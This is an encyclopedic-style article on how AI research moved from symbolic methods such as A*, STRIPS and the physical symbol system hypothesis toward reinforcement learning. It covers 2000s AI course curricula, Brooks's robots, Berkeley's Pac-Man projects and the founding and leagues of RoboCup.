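# Robot soccer, symbolic AI and the turn to video games in AI research

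## Background: writing down knowledge and learning from reward

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that tries to build machines that can do tasks that require intelligence in people, such as proving theorems, finding routes or playing chess. Around 2000, newcomers usually encountered it through a university course on logic, search and planning, or through a robotics contest such as RoboCup, an annual tournament in which teams of real or simulated robots play soccer. Over the next fifteen years, many researchers moved their experiments into video games. These experiments produced the first widely noticed results of deep reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error learning with many-layered neural networks.

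Two ways of getting a machine to act sensibly underlie that move. A programmer can write down what is true of the world and have the machine reason from it, or define a reward and let the machine find out by trial and error what earns it.

### Symbolic AI: states, operators and search

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit symbols and rules and reasons over them by search or logic. Its best-known definition of a symbol comes from *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture. They define symbols as physical patterns that combine into larger expressions, and a symbol system as a machine that creates, modifies, copies and destroys such expressions. An expression stands for an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Newell and Simon proposed that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient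 means for general intelligent action". They offered this as an empirical hypothesis that might turn out false, and many people have criticized it.

They also defined what a problem is. To state one, a system needs a test that recognizes a solution and a generator that produces candidates. To solve it, the system generates candidates until one passes the test. In practice, the program starts from a description of the present situation (the state) and applies operators, each of which turns one state into another, until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal. Search is the process of deciding which operators to try, and in what order.

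Route-finding makes a good small case. Suppose a driver in Ashby wants the shortest way to Easton. The state is the town the driver is in, the operators are the roads, and the goal is to be in Easton. The roads are:

- Ashby to Brook, 3 km, and Ashby to Carley, 7 km
- Brook to Carley, 3 km, and Brook to Dunmore, 2 km
- Carley to Easton, 4 km, and Dunmore to Easton, 9 km

The program also estimates each town's road distance to Easton using the straight-line distance: 8 km for Ashby, 6 for Brook, 4 for Carley and 7 for Dunmore. No road can be shorter than the straight line, so these estimates may be too low but never too high. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) presents A* (pronounced "A star"), an algorithm that uses such estimates. A* keeps a list of towns it has found but not yet explored. For each one, it adds the distance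 traveled to reach it to the estimate of the distance remaining, then explores the town with the lowest total.

| Step | Town explored | List afterward (distance so far + estimate = total) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ashby | Brook 3 + 6 = 9; Carley 7 + 4 = 11 |
| 2 | Brook | Carley 6 + 4 = 10; Dunmore 5 + 7 = 12 |
| 3 | Carley | Easton 10 + 0 = 10; Dunmore 5 + 7 = 12 |
| 4 | Easton | Goal reached, stop |

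At step 2 the program finds that Carley is closer through Brook (6 km) than by the direct road (7 km), and it corrects the entry. It never explores Dunmore, because any route through there must be at least 12 km long and the program already has one of 10 km. A cruder search that always went to the town nearest the goal, ignoring the distance already covered, would have taken the direct road to Carley and produced an 11 km route.

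Hart and his co-authors proved that A* always finds a shortest path, provided that the estimate is never too high and every step has at least some fixed positive length. Until the search ends, some town on the best route is always on the list of towns to explore, and its total cannot exceed the true length of that route. A longer route to the goal has a higher total, so the program will explore that town before it accepts the longer route. An estimate of zero everywhere would also never be too high, and A* would still find the 10 km route, but it would do extra work by exploring Dunmore on the way.

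This saving matters a great deal in larger problems. If every state offers B choices, a search D steps deep has about B to the power D branches, so three choices and twenty steps give about 3.5 billion. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that cuts this growth, and Newell and Simon held that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. They contrasted chess programs, whose search trees could run to a million branches, with grandmasters, who seldom consider more than a hundred. They did not treat the amount of search as a measure of intelligence. A program that knows enough algebra to subtract and divide in the right order can solve a simple equation with hardly any search.

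A town is a very simple state. For a robot that moves objects, the state has to record many facts at once, which can be written as logical formulas. The planning program STRIPS (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) represents the world as a collection of such formulas and searches for a sequence of operators leading to a world in which the goal formula can be proven true. Each operator has conditions that must hold beforehand, facts it adds and facts it removes. Say the robot is in room 2, a box is in room 1, and the goal is to have the box in room 2. The operator "push the box from room 1 to room 2" requires the robot to be in room 1 with the box, which is false at the start. The operator "go from room 2 to room 1" makes it true, so the plan is to go to room 1 and then push the box to room 2.

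A* and STRIPS both depend on somebody having written down, correctly and in advance, what each operator does.

### Reinforcement learning: reward, policy and Q-value

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) summarize its standard formal setting in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. The learner, called an agent, is a program or robot. At each time step, the agent perceives the state of its environment and chooses an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, such as going left with probability 0.9.

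The aim is to maximize the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the next step, 0.9 on the step after that and 0.81 on the one after that. A reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted sum of 10.

The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Passing the ball may give a soccer robot no immediate reward but still have a high Q-value, because goals tend to follow. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy could take the action with the highest value in each state, without needing a map or a plan.

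The agent does not know them, of course, and has to estimate them from experience. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does this one step at a time. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then makes this change:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q-value available in s′) − Q(s, a)]

The first two terms inside the brackets are the reward just received and the discounted value of the best next action. Their sum, the target, is a new estimate of the value of the action just taken. The whole bracket is the error, the difference between the target and the old estimate. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update.

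If the current value is 2, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9 and the best next value is 5, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and the error is 3.5. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is 2 + 0.35 = 2.35. If the same thing happened again, the value would rise to 2.665, and after 22 updates in total, less than a tenth of the original gap would remain. The steps are small because one experience may be a fluke, and because the target depends on an estimate that will change as the agent learns more about s′. These updates spread reward backward, so the action just before the goal gains value first, then the action before that.

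An agent that always took the action it currently rated highest might never discover a better one, so it usually explores, for example by acting at random one time in ten. Q-learning and the other classic method, Sarsa, differ in whether their estimates take these random moves into account. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning its target uses the next action the agent takes, so its Q-values describe the policy the agent is following, random moves included. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning its target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whatever the agent does next, so its Q-values move toward those of the best policy even while the agent explores.

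A common textbook exercise shows how Q-learning and Sarsa differ. An agent must walk alongside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 if it falls. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right at the edge, so an occasional random move sends the agent over. Sarsa learns a longer path farther from the edge and collects more reward during training.

### From tables to features

The simplest way to store Q-values is a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. With such a table, Q-learning's estimates provably converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

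The condition causes no difficulty in tic-tac-toe, where nine squares with three possible contents give at most 19,683 boards. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and memory is only part of the problem. A table entry improves only when the agent visits that state. In a large world, nearly every state the agent meets is new to it, so the table holds no learned value for it.

The usual remedy is function approximation, in which the agent estimates values with a formula or a neural network instead of a table. One experience can then change the estimates for many states, including ones the agent has never been in. The formula works on features, which are quantities computed from the raw input and often chosen by hand. A soccer agent might use the distance to the nearest opponent as a feature, and estimate the value of holding on to the ball as that distance multiplied by a weight. With a weight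 of 0.2 and an opponent 10 meters away, the estimate is 2. If the agent has the same experience as before, with a target of 5.5, the error is 3.5. Learning changes the weight by step size × error × feature. With a step size of 0.001, the change is 0.035, so the weight becomes 0.235 and the estimate 2.35, as in the table. The estimate for an opponent 8 meters away also rises, from 1.6 to 1.88, though the agent has never been in that situation.

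How well this works depends heavily on the features. A weighted sum cannot express that one feature is good only when another is present. For a robot balancing a pole, fast rotation is bad if the pole is leaning the same way and good if the pole is swinging back upright. A sum of separate terms for angle and speed misses this, so the designer has to supply a feature that combines the two. Tile coding, a more systematic approach, lays several slightly shifted, overlapping grids over the range of possible states and treats every grid cell as a feature that is either on or off. Nearby states share many cells, so learning about one state also changes the estimates for those near it, but not for distant states, which share none. *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup-Soccer Keepaway* (Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann, 2005) combined tile coding with Sarsa for simulated soccer players.

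The convergence proof for tables does not apply to function approximation, and when the agent learns off-policy, as in Q-learning, its estimates can grow without limit. Hand-chosen features also bring back some of the labor of symbolic AI, since somebody must know the task well enough to choose them. A neural network can learn its own features from raw input, but for a long time networks with many layers were difficult to train.

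### Outline of events, 1992 to today

- 1992: Watkins and Peter Dayan published the full convergence proof for Q-learning. At IBM, Gerald Tesauro reported on TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon with a neural network by playing against itself.
- 1994: Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan introduced the method now called Sarsa.
- 1997: IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The first RoboCup took place in Nagoya, Japan.
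- 2001–2005: Stone and colleagues developed their soccer learners, with a first paper in 2001, another in 2003 and the full account in 2005.
- 2013: Marc Bellemare and colleagues published the Arcade Learning Environment, which turned Atari games into a shared testbed. The London company DeepMind presented the deep Q-network, which learned several of those games from the screen image. An extended version appeared in *Nature* in 2015.
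- 2016–2017: DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games.
- 2018: Barto and Sutton (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning, 2nd Edition*, included Atari, AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero among the case studies of the field's standard textbook.
- 2019: OpenAI's system for the team game Dota 2 beat the reigning world champions, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II.
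- 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model whose training included reinforcement learning with rewards derived from human judgments.
- 2024 to today: AI companies have trained language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer and issue the reward.

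## Symbolic AI as it was taught in the 2000s, and the objections to it

Students who took an introductory AI course in the early 2000s usually spent much of it on symbolic methods such as A*, logical inference and STRIPS. These methods are associated with the physical symbol system hypothesis, a thesis about the nature of intelligence from Newell and Simon's Turing lecture.

### The hypothesis, term by term

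Newell and Simon defined each term in their claim that symbol systems have the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action.

They used "general intelligent action" to mean action with the same scope as human action, so playing excellent chess would not be enough. In any real situation, the system must be able to behave in a way that suits its goals and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

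"Physical" means that the system obeys the laws of physics and that engineers could build one, so the definition can cover both a brain and a computer. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence. On this view, a computer that runs an ordinary payroll program could become intelligent if it had enough memory and ran the right program instead. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including people, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system.

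Newell and Simon said that an intelligent computation must work on symbolic expressions, some of which are themselves instructions that the system can carry out. This is a stronger claim than that a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation somebody can specify, which leaves open what form an intelligent computation takes. They noted that Lisp, the programming language that John McCarthy created in 1959–60, comes very close to their definition of such a system. A Lisp program is itself a nested list of symbols, so one program can write or alter another.

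Newell and Simon knew of no way to prove the hypothesis by logic, so they turned to evidence. They supported sufficiency with the programs that researchers had built over the previous twenty years to play games, schedule work, interpret scenes and handle language. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where experimenters had recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, and had then written programs that went through similar steps. Many of the mechanisms in the General Problem Solver, an early program that kept general problem-solving methods separate from knowledge of any one task, came from such recordings. They also counted the lack of rivals in their favor, since neither behaviorism nor Gestalt psychology offered anything as specific as a working program.

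The evidence is too weak to establish the thesis that symbol manipulation is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, because each program showed some intelligence in only one area. Failed programs cannot refute sufficiency, because a defender can always answer that they were too small or badly organized. The lack of rival approaches supported necessity, but only until a rival appeared. Necessity is also easier to refute than sufficiency, since one generally intelligent machine that worked without symbols would be enough.

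### Successes and limits by 2000

Symbolic programs did best at tasks with clear rules. When Newell and Simon gave their lecture, chess programs were competing with serious amateurs. Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov by searching about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula its engineers had tuned with grandmasters' help.

Expert systems took symbolic AI into business. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and chains the rules together to reach a conclusion. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford wrote in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to diagnose blood infections and recommend antibiotics. XCON selected the components for customers' computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. Prospector, whose developers included Peter Hart of the A* paper, helped locate a molybdenum deposit in Washington State. NASA's Remote Agent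 software planned and carried out its own activities aboard the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for parts of several days in May 1999. *An Integrative Framework for Artificial Intelligence Education* (Langley, 2019) also counts among the field's visible successes SHRDLU, a 1972 program that followed typed English instructions about toy blocks, and TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated combat aircraft.

In each of these cases, people had described the task to the machine beforehand, and they had to redo much of that work for the next task. Newell and Simon acknowledged that each major new undertaking required substantial system-building, and that nobody yet understood how a system could come up with its own states and operators for a new problem. A route-finding program, for example, represents towns and roads because its programmer chose them.

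By 1990 some researchers thought the field was stuck, including Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) complained that his colleagues were only making small improvements to old demonstrations. He wrote that small AI companies were folding and that large companies were profiting mainly from techniques researchers already considered out of date.

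### What the courses contained

The standard textbook was *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first published in 1995, with new editions in 2003, 2009 and 2020. Florida State University used the 2003 edition in the fall of 2004, and its course page, *CAP 4601 Fall 2004* (2004), lists what students did in each of the fourteen teaching weeks.

| Topic | Weeks | One thing students had to do |
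|---|---|---|
| Introduction and agents | 2 | Calculate how large a table an agent would need to look up every action |
| Search | 2 | Identify the operators, goal test and path cost in a set of problems |
| Logic | 3 | Decide what follows from a series of if-then statements about a unicorn |
| Knowledge representation | 1 | Describe a semantic network, a diagram of linked concepts |
| Planning | 1 | Write the steps of a plan in the STRIPS language |
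| Uncertainty and decisions | 2 | Derive Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence |
| Learning | 2 | Trace the learning procedure of a perceptron, a very simple neural network |
| Philosophy and social risks | 1 | Discuss six potential threats to society from AI |

Half of the teaching weeks covered search, logic, knowledge representation and planning, and two covered learning. The reading skipped from chapter 20 to chapter 26, leaving out the chapters on reinforcement learning, perception and robotics.

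In one of the logic exercises, students had to translate "All Germans speak the same languages" into first-order logic, a formal language for making statements about objects and their relations. One answer is that for any x, any y and any language l, if x and y are German and x speaks l, then y speaks l. Given that Anna and Bernd are German and that Anna speaks Turkish, a program can then conclude that Bernd speaks Turkish. The program's reasoning is correct, but its conclusion is absurd because the original sentence is false.

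Other universities gave logic a similar place. According to the University of Washington's *Course Description* (2004), students began with Lisp and studied knowledge representation in first-order logic in depth before moving on to search, learning and neural networks. Steve Tanimoto, who taught the course, listed symbolic programming first among its techniques on the opening slide. The topics in the University of Wisconsin's *Course Overview, Syllabus and Requirements*, an undated page from about the same period, run from problem solving and search through deduction and planning to uncertainty and learning. In 2004, according to the University of Puget Sound's *Previous Weeks in SCXT 350*, students learned Newell and Simon's view that search is the main mechanism of problem solving, and then turned to expert systems.

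MIT students spent much more time on machine learning. In the spring of 2005, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Artificial Intelligence* (2005) required them to be able to read and write Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, but six of the first twelve lectures on its calendar were about learning. A year earlier, the calendar for MIT's *6.034* (2004) ended with neural networks and support vector machines, which sort examples into two classes by finding the widest gap between them. The content depended a good deal on who was teaching, though, and in the fall of 2006 the same course started with symbolic integration (doing calculus by applying rules), followed by goals and rules, search, and games.

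Lisp was the main language of American AI, but it was no longer universal by the early 2000s, when students at Wisconsin wrote their assignments in Java. Prolog, a language from the 1970s, is even closer to logic. A Prolog programmer writes facts and rules, such as "x is a grandparent of z if x is a parent of some y and y is a parent of z", and then asks a question. The system works backward from the question to facts that would answer it. This is called backward chaining, and Florida State students studied it in week 7.

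The five universities are a tiny sample, all American, and only Florida State's calendar gives a full weekly breakdown. A broader survey, *The Pedagogy of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris and Kiefer, 2004), found that instructors at less research-oriented institutions in the United States spent significantly less class time on several current topics and significantly more on several outdated ones. National guidelines did little to reduce this difference. *Augmenting AI Coursework Through Undergraduate Research* (2004) describes the recommended computing curriculum of 2001 as leaving departments a good deal of freedom in AI.

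### The cost of writing knowledge down

Critics of symbolic AI objected that people have to supply the knowledge, and that the amount needed is unlimited. The frame problem is the clearest example. Suppose a robot's description of the world contains 100 facts and the robot has 20 possible actions. Pushing a box changes the location of the box but not the color of the walls, and in ordinary logic the programmer has to state that the color stays the same. If every pair of fact and action needs its own statement, the programmer has to write up to 2,000.

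STRIPS avoids this by assuming that anything an operator does not explicitly add or remove stays as it was. This saves a lot of writing, but it fails when an action has a side effect that nobody listed. If there is a lamp on the box, the lamp moves too, but the program will keep looking for it in the old room. Brooks acknowledged that there were technical ways around the frame problem but thought that each brought problems of its own.

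Newell and Simon answered the general complaint by saying they expected researchers to find common components, such as methods for representing goals or controlling search, that would make new systems easier to build. Reusable methods do help, but they do not supply the facts about boxes and lamps. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the largest attempt to provide such facts. Its staff spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand.

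Langley offers a different defense, arguing that learning does not remove the need to think about representation. A learning method always improves something, such as a set of rules or a formula for scoring positions, and nobody can understand the method without first understanding what it improves. Langley would therefore leave learning to a second course. This is a good argument about the order of teaching, but it does not address the complaint about the work of writing facts by hand, since a program that learns 2,000 facts still saves somebody that work.

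### How symbols get their meaning

Even a complete description leaves open what connects it to the world. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything to the system itself, when their meanings seem to be only in the heads of the people who use it. He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where a reader who knows no characters to begin with finds each one defined only by other unknown characters. He sketched a solution in which symbols are built up from two kinds of nonsymbolic representation: copies of what the senses receive, and detectors, some innate and some learned, that pick out the features by which things belong to a category.

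Newell and Simon's definition already partly answers Harnad's objection, because it ties what an expression stands for to what the system can do with it. When a robot uses the symbol for a box to find and push the box, the symbol is connected to the box through the robot's sensors and motors. When a route planner runs on a desk, its symbols are connected to the roads through the driver who reads the answer. Harnad's objection therefore applies most strongly to programs that only print text. For robots, it becomes the practical question of how the program gets the symbol from the camera.

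Brooks thought that symbolic researchers had put this question off by writing the facts in by hand and assuming that specialists in computer vision would one day deliver the same facts from a camera. He doubted that any single description could serve every purpose. In a standard exercise, a monkey has to push a box under some hanging bananas and climb up, and the program receives facts about boxes, bananas and what is above what. Those facts would be useless for deciding whether the bananas were rotten.

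### Brooks and the robots without a model

Brooks proposed a rival, the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world through sensors and motors. After working this way for some years, he concluded that the need for traditional symbols soon disappears. He argued that a robot does not need to keep an internal description up to date if it can look again, since "the world is its own best model".

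Brooks's first argument came from evolution. By his dates, single-celled life arose about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while the immediate predecessors of the great apes appeared only 18 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. If evolution took so long over moving and sensing and so little time over reasoning, he argued, reasoning must be fairly simple once the rest is in place. He considered the opposite reading, that progress sped up because symbols were the key invention, so researchers can start with symbols. He rejected it because symbol-based mobile robots performed worse than his own. The time evolution took is weak evidence for either reading, because it does not measure how hard something is to engineer.

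Brooks's robots were his stronger argument. He built them in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and could work without the layers above it. The first robot, Allen, had three layers. The lowest avoided collisions by treating each sonar echo as a force that pushed the robot away and weakened with the square of the distance. The second chose a random direction about every ten seconds, and the third headed for distant places. The higher layers added their own direction to the push from obstacles, so Allen kept avoiding collisions while it wandered or traveled.

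The robot Herbert roamed offices and collected empty soda cans from desks. A laser system steered it until it faced a can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's own program started reaching when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert would therefore also take a can that a person handed to it, although nobody had programmed it to do so. The six-legged robot Genghis walked over rough ground without a central record of where its body or even any single leg was.

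Brooks's robots were demonstrations, and he gave no success rates and did not test them against symbolic robots on the same task. People who heard his talks often objected that the approach could not scale up to harder tasks. He answered that nobody criticizes a medical expert system for being unable to climb mountains, and that an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though elephants do not play chess. He acknowledged that symbolic researchers were hoping their sophisticated reasoning in very simple worlds would carry over to messy ones, while he was hoping his robots' simple behavior in messy worlds would grow sophisticated. He did not yet know how to make more than about a dozen behaviors cooperate, or how to automate writing them, so his method also relied on hand labor.

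Vera and Simon replied in 1993 that such robots were symbol systems after all, and that they were unlikely to extend to complex tasks. Toto, one of Brooks's own machines, lends some support to the first claim. It built a map in which each landmark had its own small program, linked to those of neighboring landmarks, and used the links to find its way. Each program stood for a place and let the robot act on it, which is close to what Newell and Simon meant by a symbol.

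The reply weakens the hypothesis, however. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* summarizes David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau's argument that if any signal inside a machine counts as a symbol, then everyone except dualists and mystics already accepts that symbols are sufficient for intelligence. The hypothesis then means only that a computer could be intelligent, and it gives no reason to prefer logic and planning to layers of reflexes.

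### Pac-Man and soccer in the classroom

While this argument continued, John DeNero and Dan Klein at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote student programming projects based on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. In *Teaching Introductory Artificial Intelligence with Pac-Man* (2010), they explain that they wanted one setting for the many unrelated topics in an AI course, and that it had to allow for chance, opponents and hidden information.

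In the first project, students write several search algorithms, including A*. Finding a path to one fixed square is easy because a maze with 100 open squares has only 100 states. Eating every dot is much harder because the state must also record which dots are left. Thirty dots give about 1.07 billion combinations, and 100 possible positions for Pac-Man bring the total to about 107 billion states. DeNero and Klein knew of no heuristic good enough for A* to solve the large mazes efficiently, so they made solving them an optional contest.

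The second project adds the ghosts. Suppose going left earns Pac-Man 10 points or 0, depending on what a ghost does, and going right earns 4 either way. The minimax algorithm assumes the ghost will make the worst move for Pac-Man, so it compares 0 with 4 and goes right. Expectimax assumes the ghost moves by chance. If both moves are equally likely, it compares an average of 5 with 4 and goes left.

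In the third project, students implement Q-learning, first with a table and then with features they choose. Features that had worked in their hand-written scoring formulas did not always work for the learner, because of errors in its estimates during training. In the fourth project, Pac-Man hunts invisible ghosts using noisy distance readings. To make sure students wrote general algorithms and not code that worked only for Pac-Man, DeNero and Klein also tested the search code on a sliding-tile puzzle and the learning code on a simulated crawling robot. UC Berkeley's online guide, *The Pac-Man Projects*, likewise describes the aim as teaching foundational concepts, not building AI for video games.

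To make room, DeNero and Klein dropped logical reasoning and planning, which together took up four of the fourteen weeks in Florida State's course. Enrollment rose 69% in the semester after the course introduced Pac-Man, and in a survey 65% of students named the projects as what had worked best. By 2010, at least ten courses around the world had used the projects. The enrollment figure does not isolate the game's effect, because the projects were part of a wider redesign and there was no comparison group.

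Langley reviewed the websites of ten undergraduate AI courses at major American universities, nine from 2018 and one from 2017, and rated them on integration, representation, cumulative structure, programming and breadth. No course was rated "good" on any criterion. Berkeley's was rated "medium" for cumulative structure and "poor" for the rest. Langley objected to exercises in which students add a small amount of code to a program they are given, because they never learn to build a system themselves. DeNero and Klein deliberately provided most of the code so that students could concentrate on the algorithms. They and Langley disagree about whether a first course should teach students to build intelligent systems or to understand the methods inside them. Langley admits that the ratings are subjective and that many instructors would not consider low scores a fault.

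Games also entered AI teaching through class projects and course materials. *Teaching Artificial Intelligence and Robotics via Games* (Wong, Zink and Koenig, 2010) describes AI class projects at the University of Southern California, which had just created bachelor's and master's degrees in game development. In the spring of 2007, a Duke University course site included the paper by Stone and colleagues on keepaway, a soccer drill in which one team of simulated players tries to keep the ball from another. In 2010, the materials for an AI course at the University of Texas at Austin included slides on the same work by Peter Stone, who taught there. A folder of course slides at the University of Alberta contained *Using Interactive Play to Explore How We Think* (Pham, 2001), a newspaper interview with the researcher John Laird, who considered video games perfect laboratories for AI. Instructors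 had this material on hand, but the files don't show how much class time they gave it.

### AI courses since 2018

The topics in Russell and Norvig's textbook are still taught, but learning now takes up more of the time. Eight of the ten courses in Langley's review used the textbook, and most spent several sessions each on search and games, constraints and logic, probability, and statistical learning. One covered almost only statistical learning. Margaret Fleck taught AI at Harvey Mudd College in 1998 and 2000, and then at the University of Illinois from 2018 to 2021, to about 350 students a term. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Fleck calls the textbook too long for a typical student and too focused on logic. Fleck's notes put more weight on statistical and neural methods, and students wrote their assignments in Python, including a neural network that classifies data.

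In *historically grounded ai*, Goree (2025) gives one lecturer's more recent account of teaching undergraduates who want to learn how systems such as ChatGPT work but lack the background. Goree organized the course around the history of the field and the people in it, moving from the classic topics to large language models. The topics ended up much like Russell and Norvig's, because Goree found the background for modern neural networks much easier to teach alongside the older ideas.

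## Robot soccer as a standard problem for AI

The founders of RoboCup thought AI was about to lose computer chess, its old shared task, and proposed soccer as the next one. They also hoped soccer would bring together the researchers who built planning systems and those who, like Brooks, built reactive ones.

### Grand challenges, landmark projects and standard problems

Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's computer science laboratory in Tokyo and Minoru Asada of Osaka University were among the founders of RoboCup. Around the time of the first tournament, they and their colleagues explained in the paper *RoboCup* what kind of project they had in mind.

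They called a project a grand challenge if its success would have a large social impact. A program that reliably diagnosed illness in places without doctors would qualify. A landmark project has a goal that does little good in itself, but researchers cannot reach it without inventing technology that is useful elsewhere. Their example was the Apollo program. They thought the direct economic benefit of landing a man on the moon was slim, but the technology behind the landing became a foundation of American industry. A standard problem is a task that many researchers share so that they can compare theories, algorithms and designs on it.

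Kitano and his co-authors described RoboCup as a landmark project and a standard problem. It was not a grand challenge, because a robot that plays soccer has little social or economic effect.

These two roles can conflict, since a landmark project has to excite people and a standard problem has to measure accurately. Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011) pointed out in *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* that a strong benchmark may not inspire young people, and that the parts of a contest the public enjoys may contribute little to science. They knew this difficulty first-hand from helping to run a rival contest for humanoid robots.

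According to Kitano and colleagues, chess had worked well as a standard problem largely because everyone could see how much progress there was. A chess player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% against them. Programs and people play by the same rules, so one scale covers both. Robot soccer has no such scale, because a team's results show only how it did against that year's other robot teams, and they can't be compared with human results until robots play people.

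### How soccer differs from chess

Kitano and his co-authors listed five differences between the two games. The last column of the table gives an example of what each one means for a program.

| | Chess | Soccer | Consequence in soccer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Static | Dynamic | The ball keeps rolling while the program works out what to do |
| Changes of state | Players take turns | Real time | Everybody acts at once, and a late decision may be worthless |
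| Information | Complete | Incomplete | A robot sees only part of the field |
| Sensor readings | Symbolic | Non-symbolic | A camera delivers colored dots, and the program has to find the ball among them |
| Control | Central | Distributed | Each robot decides for itself and can exchange only limited messages with its teammates |

The methods taught in AI courses at the time have difficulty with nearly every row of the table. Deep Blue had about three minutes per move, and the position did not change while it computed. In robot soccer, a ball rolling at 1 meter per second travels half a meter while a robot plans for half a second, and the field for the smallest robots was only 2.74 meters long. STRIPS assumes that anything an operator does not change stays the same, but opponents constantly change the situation. A* has to start from a known state, but a robot with a narrow camera view often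 does not know what state it is in.

Brooks's layered robots would cope better with a fast ball. Kitano and colleagues thought that such an approach might work for chasing and dodging, but that soccer also needs a team strategy, which reflexes alone cannot provide. Planning might supply the strategy but be too slow to keep up with the ball. They therefore made combining reflexes with planning one of the main research questions.

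They also compared soccer with the simpler tasks that researchers already used to study teams of agents. In the pursuit game, several predators try to catch a prey. Tileworld was basically a task for a single agent. Neither required a team to make and change its plans together while another team tried to stop it.

The comparison is good evidence that chess leaves out much of what a robot needs, but not that soccer is the best replacement. Driving in traffic and searching a collapsed building differ from chess in the same ways. Soccer is also more orderly than most real environments. Anderson and colleagues noted that field lines and team uniforms make it much easier for a robot to work out where it is and what it is looking at. Soccer's advantage over the alternatives was that people everywhere already knew the rules and liked to watch.

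### From a Tokyo workshop to Nagoya

According to the RoboCup Federation's *A Brief History of RoboCup*, Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia was the first to mention soccer-playing robots, in the 1992 paper *On Seeing Robots*. Mackworth's group later published a series of papers about its own robot soccer project, Dynamo. Working independently of Mackworth, a group of Japanese researchers held a workshop on grand challenges for AI in Tokyo in October 1992, where the discussion turned to soccer. They then studied the project's technical and financial feasibility and its possible effect on society, drafted rules, and built prototype robots and simulators.

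In June 1993 Asada, Kitano and Yasuo Kuniyoshi decided to launch a contest named the Robot J-League after Japan's new professional soccer league. Within a month, so many researchers abroad had asked to join that the founders renamed it the Robot World Cup Initiative, or RoboCup.

Several people were already using soccer in their research. Itsuki Noda, at a Japanese government laboratory, was writing a soccer simulator to study teams of agents. The first version was in Lisp. Noda's team distributed the next version, written in C++, over the web, and it became the official Soccer Server of RoboCup. At Carnegie Mellon University, Manuela Veloso and her student Peter Stone were working on soccer robots.

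In August 1995, the organizers announced that the first tournament would take place two years later, which gave teams time to find money and build robots. They held a rehearsal in Osaka in November 1996, with eight teams in the simulator and a demonstration by real robots. The first official RoboCup followed in Nagoya in August 1997, alongside a major AI conference.

According to the Federation, over 40 teams and over 5,000 spectators attended. The organizers' report, *RoboCup-97* by Noda, Suzuki and colleagues (1998), lists 39 teams, 10 with real robots and 29 in the simulator. It also lists over 150 researchers at the technical workshop. Peter Stone later reported 35 teams from 12 countries. By any of these counts, about three quarters of the teams or more did not bring a robot.

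### The leagues

In 1997 nobody could build a team that met all the conditions in the founders' comparison with chess, so the organizers divided the problem into leagues, each of which made part of it easier.

| League | What teams played with in 1997 | What was easier |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Up to 11 programs a side on a simulated flat field | No cameras or motors, since the simulator sent each program a description of the objects its player could see |
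| Small size | Up to 5 robots a side, each at most 18 cm long, with a golf ball on a ping-pong table | A camera above the table could show the whole field |
| Middle size | Up to 5 robots a side, each within a 50 cm circle, with a red ball on a field of about 4.6 by 8.2 meters | Ball, goals and corner markers had their own colors |

The founders chose a ping-pong table because people could buy one cheaply anywhere in the world. Each small robot carried a colored ping-pong ball on top to mark its team for the overhead camera.

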